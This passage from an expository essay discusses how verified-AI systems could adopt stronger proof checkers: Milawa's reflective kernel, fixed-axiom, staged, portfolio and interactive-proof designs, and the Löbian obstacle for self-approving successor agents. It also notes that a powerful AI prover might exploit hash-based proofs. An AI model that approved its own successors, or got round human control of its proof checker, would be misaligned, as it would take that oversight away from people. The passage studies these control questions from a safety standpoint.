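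For tautologies, the possible gain is more limited. A consistent theory never proves that a formula is a tautology when it is not, so the fidelity claim, together with an added axiom that the original theory is consistent, proves that the new checker is sound. The simulation argument then applies, and switching to the new checker cannot shorten proofs of tautologies by more than a polynomial factor beyond what the axiom achieves. Nobody knows whether the axiom itself ever saves more than a polynomial factor.

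The original checker cannot justify the "switch" command, which moves from "this formula has a proof" to accepting the formula. Davis and Myreen justified it with a different theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp, accepts only true statements, whatever checkers a user installs. They also verified the 8,200 lines of machine code that run the kernel, though not the 200-line C program that starts it. Anyone who relies on this result has to trust HOL4.

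Davis's project page, *Milawa*, points out that every checker in the tower accepts only formulas that the original one accepts. The tower shortens proofs without adding new theorems. A successor based on a stronger theory would fail the fidelity test if it could prove a formula that the original logic cannot.

### Four designs

Someone who expects better proof systems to appear could plan for them in several ways.

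| Design | How it uses a better proof system | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel with declared axioms | Someone adds an axiom that the new system is sound. | The kernel and every axiom a theorem depends on |
| Staged replacement | The new checker replaces the old one. | The old checker's certificate, or an argument from outside |
| Finite portfolio | The new checker joins a list of accepted ones. | Every checker on the list |
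| Interactive proofs | A prover answers random questions. | The random choices, and a tiny chance of error |

The first design keeps the rules of inference fixed. This loses nothing essential, because Krajíček explains that an ordinary propositional calculus can p-simulate any proof system if one adds a suitable set of tautologies as axioms, and a fast program can recognize this set. People can then argue about the axioms without inspecting new software. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so if an axiom turns out to be false, people can identify the theorems that do not use it and are therefore unaffected.

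How much damage a false axiom does depends on the claim being proved. As long as the axioms are consistent, a theorem that can be checked case by case, such as "this program never erases a certain file", is true even if some of the axioms are false. But consistent axioms can still prove that a program eventually stops when it doesn't. For example, if set theory is consistent, adding the axiom "set theory is inconsistent" leaves it consistent. The resulting theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in set theory will eventually find one and stop, when in fact the program runs forever.

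People would also have to agree on the axioms. Necula expected that if everyone who received programs over the internet had to use the same logic, they would find it difficult to agree even on the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

Staged replacement makes proofs shorter than a fixed kernel because the user no longer has to include a record of the new checker's run. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) describes the long-standing disagreement over whether this is necessary. Some researchers believe that checking everything in small steps will never be efficient enough for large proofs, while others have found ways to make it tolerable. For safety, the harder question is who may approve a replacement. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest "meta-contracts", rules built into secure hardware that control how people may change other rules, for example by a vote. A vote can settle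 who has the authority to install a checker that the old one cannot certify, but it provides no evidence that the checker is sound.

Using a portfolio of checkers doesn't avoid the choice, because a finite list of checkers is itself a single checker, in which a proof consists of a number i and a proof for checker i. If no optimal system exists, some other system beats the whole portfolio. One unsound member also makes the portfolio unsound. With ten checkers that each have an independent 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that at least one is unsound is almost 10%. Requiring all ten to accept a proof of the same theorem makes errors much less likely, but then the theorem needs a manageable proof in every system, including the weakest.

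Interactive proofs avoid the limits on proof length altogether. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a method that can convince a randomized checker that a formula is a tautology. For a formula with 100 variables, it works like this:

1. The checker turns the formula into a polynomial f that has the value 1 at every assignment that makes the formula false and 0 at every other assignment. The prover claims that the sum of f over all 2^100 assignments is 0.
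2. The prover sends a polynomial g in one variable. It is supposed to give the sum of f over all values of the other 99 variables.
3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way.
4. After 100 rounds, only the value of f at a single random point remains, and the checker computes this directly.

A prover that makes a false claim has to send a wrong polynomial at some stage, and a wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few points. If the arithmetic is modulo the prime 2^127 − 1 and f has degree at most 1,000 in each variable, the prover succeeds with probability below 10^−33.

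The prover's task is difficult because it has to compute sums over as many as 2^99 assignments. A short ordinary proof of the formula does not help, because there is no known general way to turn it into the required answers. An AI that found such a proof therefore could not use this method to communicate it.

The method also falls outside Cook and Reckhow's definition, since there is no fixed string that anyone can check later. A transcript convinces only people who believe the prover could not predict the questions. Replacing the random questions with the output of a cryptographic hash function produces a fixed string, but then some strings "prove" false formulas, and security depends on nobody being able to find them. This is an uncomfortable assumption when the prover is a powerful AI. Krajíček thinks allowing randomness in the definition substantially changes the basic problems of proof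 complexity, and doubts that it will help solve the original ones.

### Agents that approve their successors

So far, people have decided when to replace a checker, but an AI system might also make such decisions about itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn. The simplest design runs into a problem they call the *Löbian obstacle*.

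Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in T that all of the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will do anything that T proves safe, so the agent needs to prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

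Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a theory T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if T proves X. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X". Adding the axiom "not X" to T gives a new theory that proves T does not prove X. The new theory therefore proves its own consistency, because adding "not X" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves X. By Gödel's theorem, the new theory is then inconsistent, so T must prove X. An agent that could approve its successor by proving such implications would therefore be able to prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

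The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, an agent with an axiom that T is sound can trust a successor that uses T alone. But if an agent starts with 100 layers of such axioms, each successor has one fewer layer than its predecessor, and the hundredth successor cannot approve another. The upgrade dilemma concerns checkers much better than the current one, whereas here the agent cannot approve even a successor as strong as itself.

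*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) emphasizes that an agent must vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make, although it cannot even affirm the soundness of its own earlier reasoning. The paper tries to avoid this problem by replacing provability with assertibility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *parametric polymorphism* is another workaround, in which agents reason about an unspecified number κ instead of a definite number of layers. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a discussion on LessWrong, such an agent never learns anything about the value of κ and can always approve a successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that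 avoid the problem.

A less ambitious solution is modeled on Milawa. The agent could require only a proof that its successor acts if and only if T proves the action safe. This is a claim about the successor's program, and Löb's theorem does not prevent T from proving it. People who believe T is sound can then conclude that the successor is safe, even though the agent cannot. As with Milawa, the successors can become faster but cannot adopt a stronger theory.

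A limit on proof length also helps. T has proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is proportional to n. If the successor considers only proofs of up to n symbols, and any false safety claim has a short refutation, then T can prove that the successor will make no mistakes. If that proof takes 10n symbols, an agent that can check a trillion symbols can approve a successor with a limit of 100 billion, which can approve one with a limit of 10 billion, and so on. This allows about twelve generations, which may be enough for many purposes.

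*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to this line of research because AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. The objection matters less for a verifier, because a neural network can search for proofs while only the checker uses formal logic. It is more serious for agents that approve their successors. If the successor is a neural network, nobody currently knows how to state its safety as a theorem, let alone prove it, so the Löbian obstacle is not yet the main difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may not write the proof checker avoids the obstacle for that component, because people decide when to replace it.
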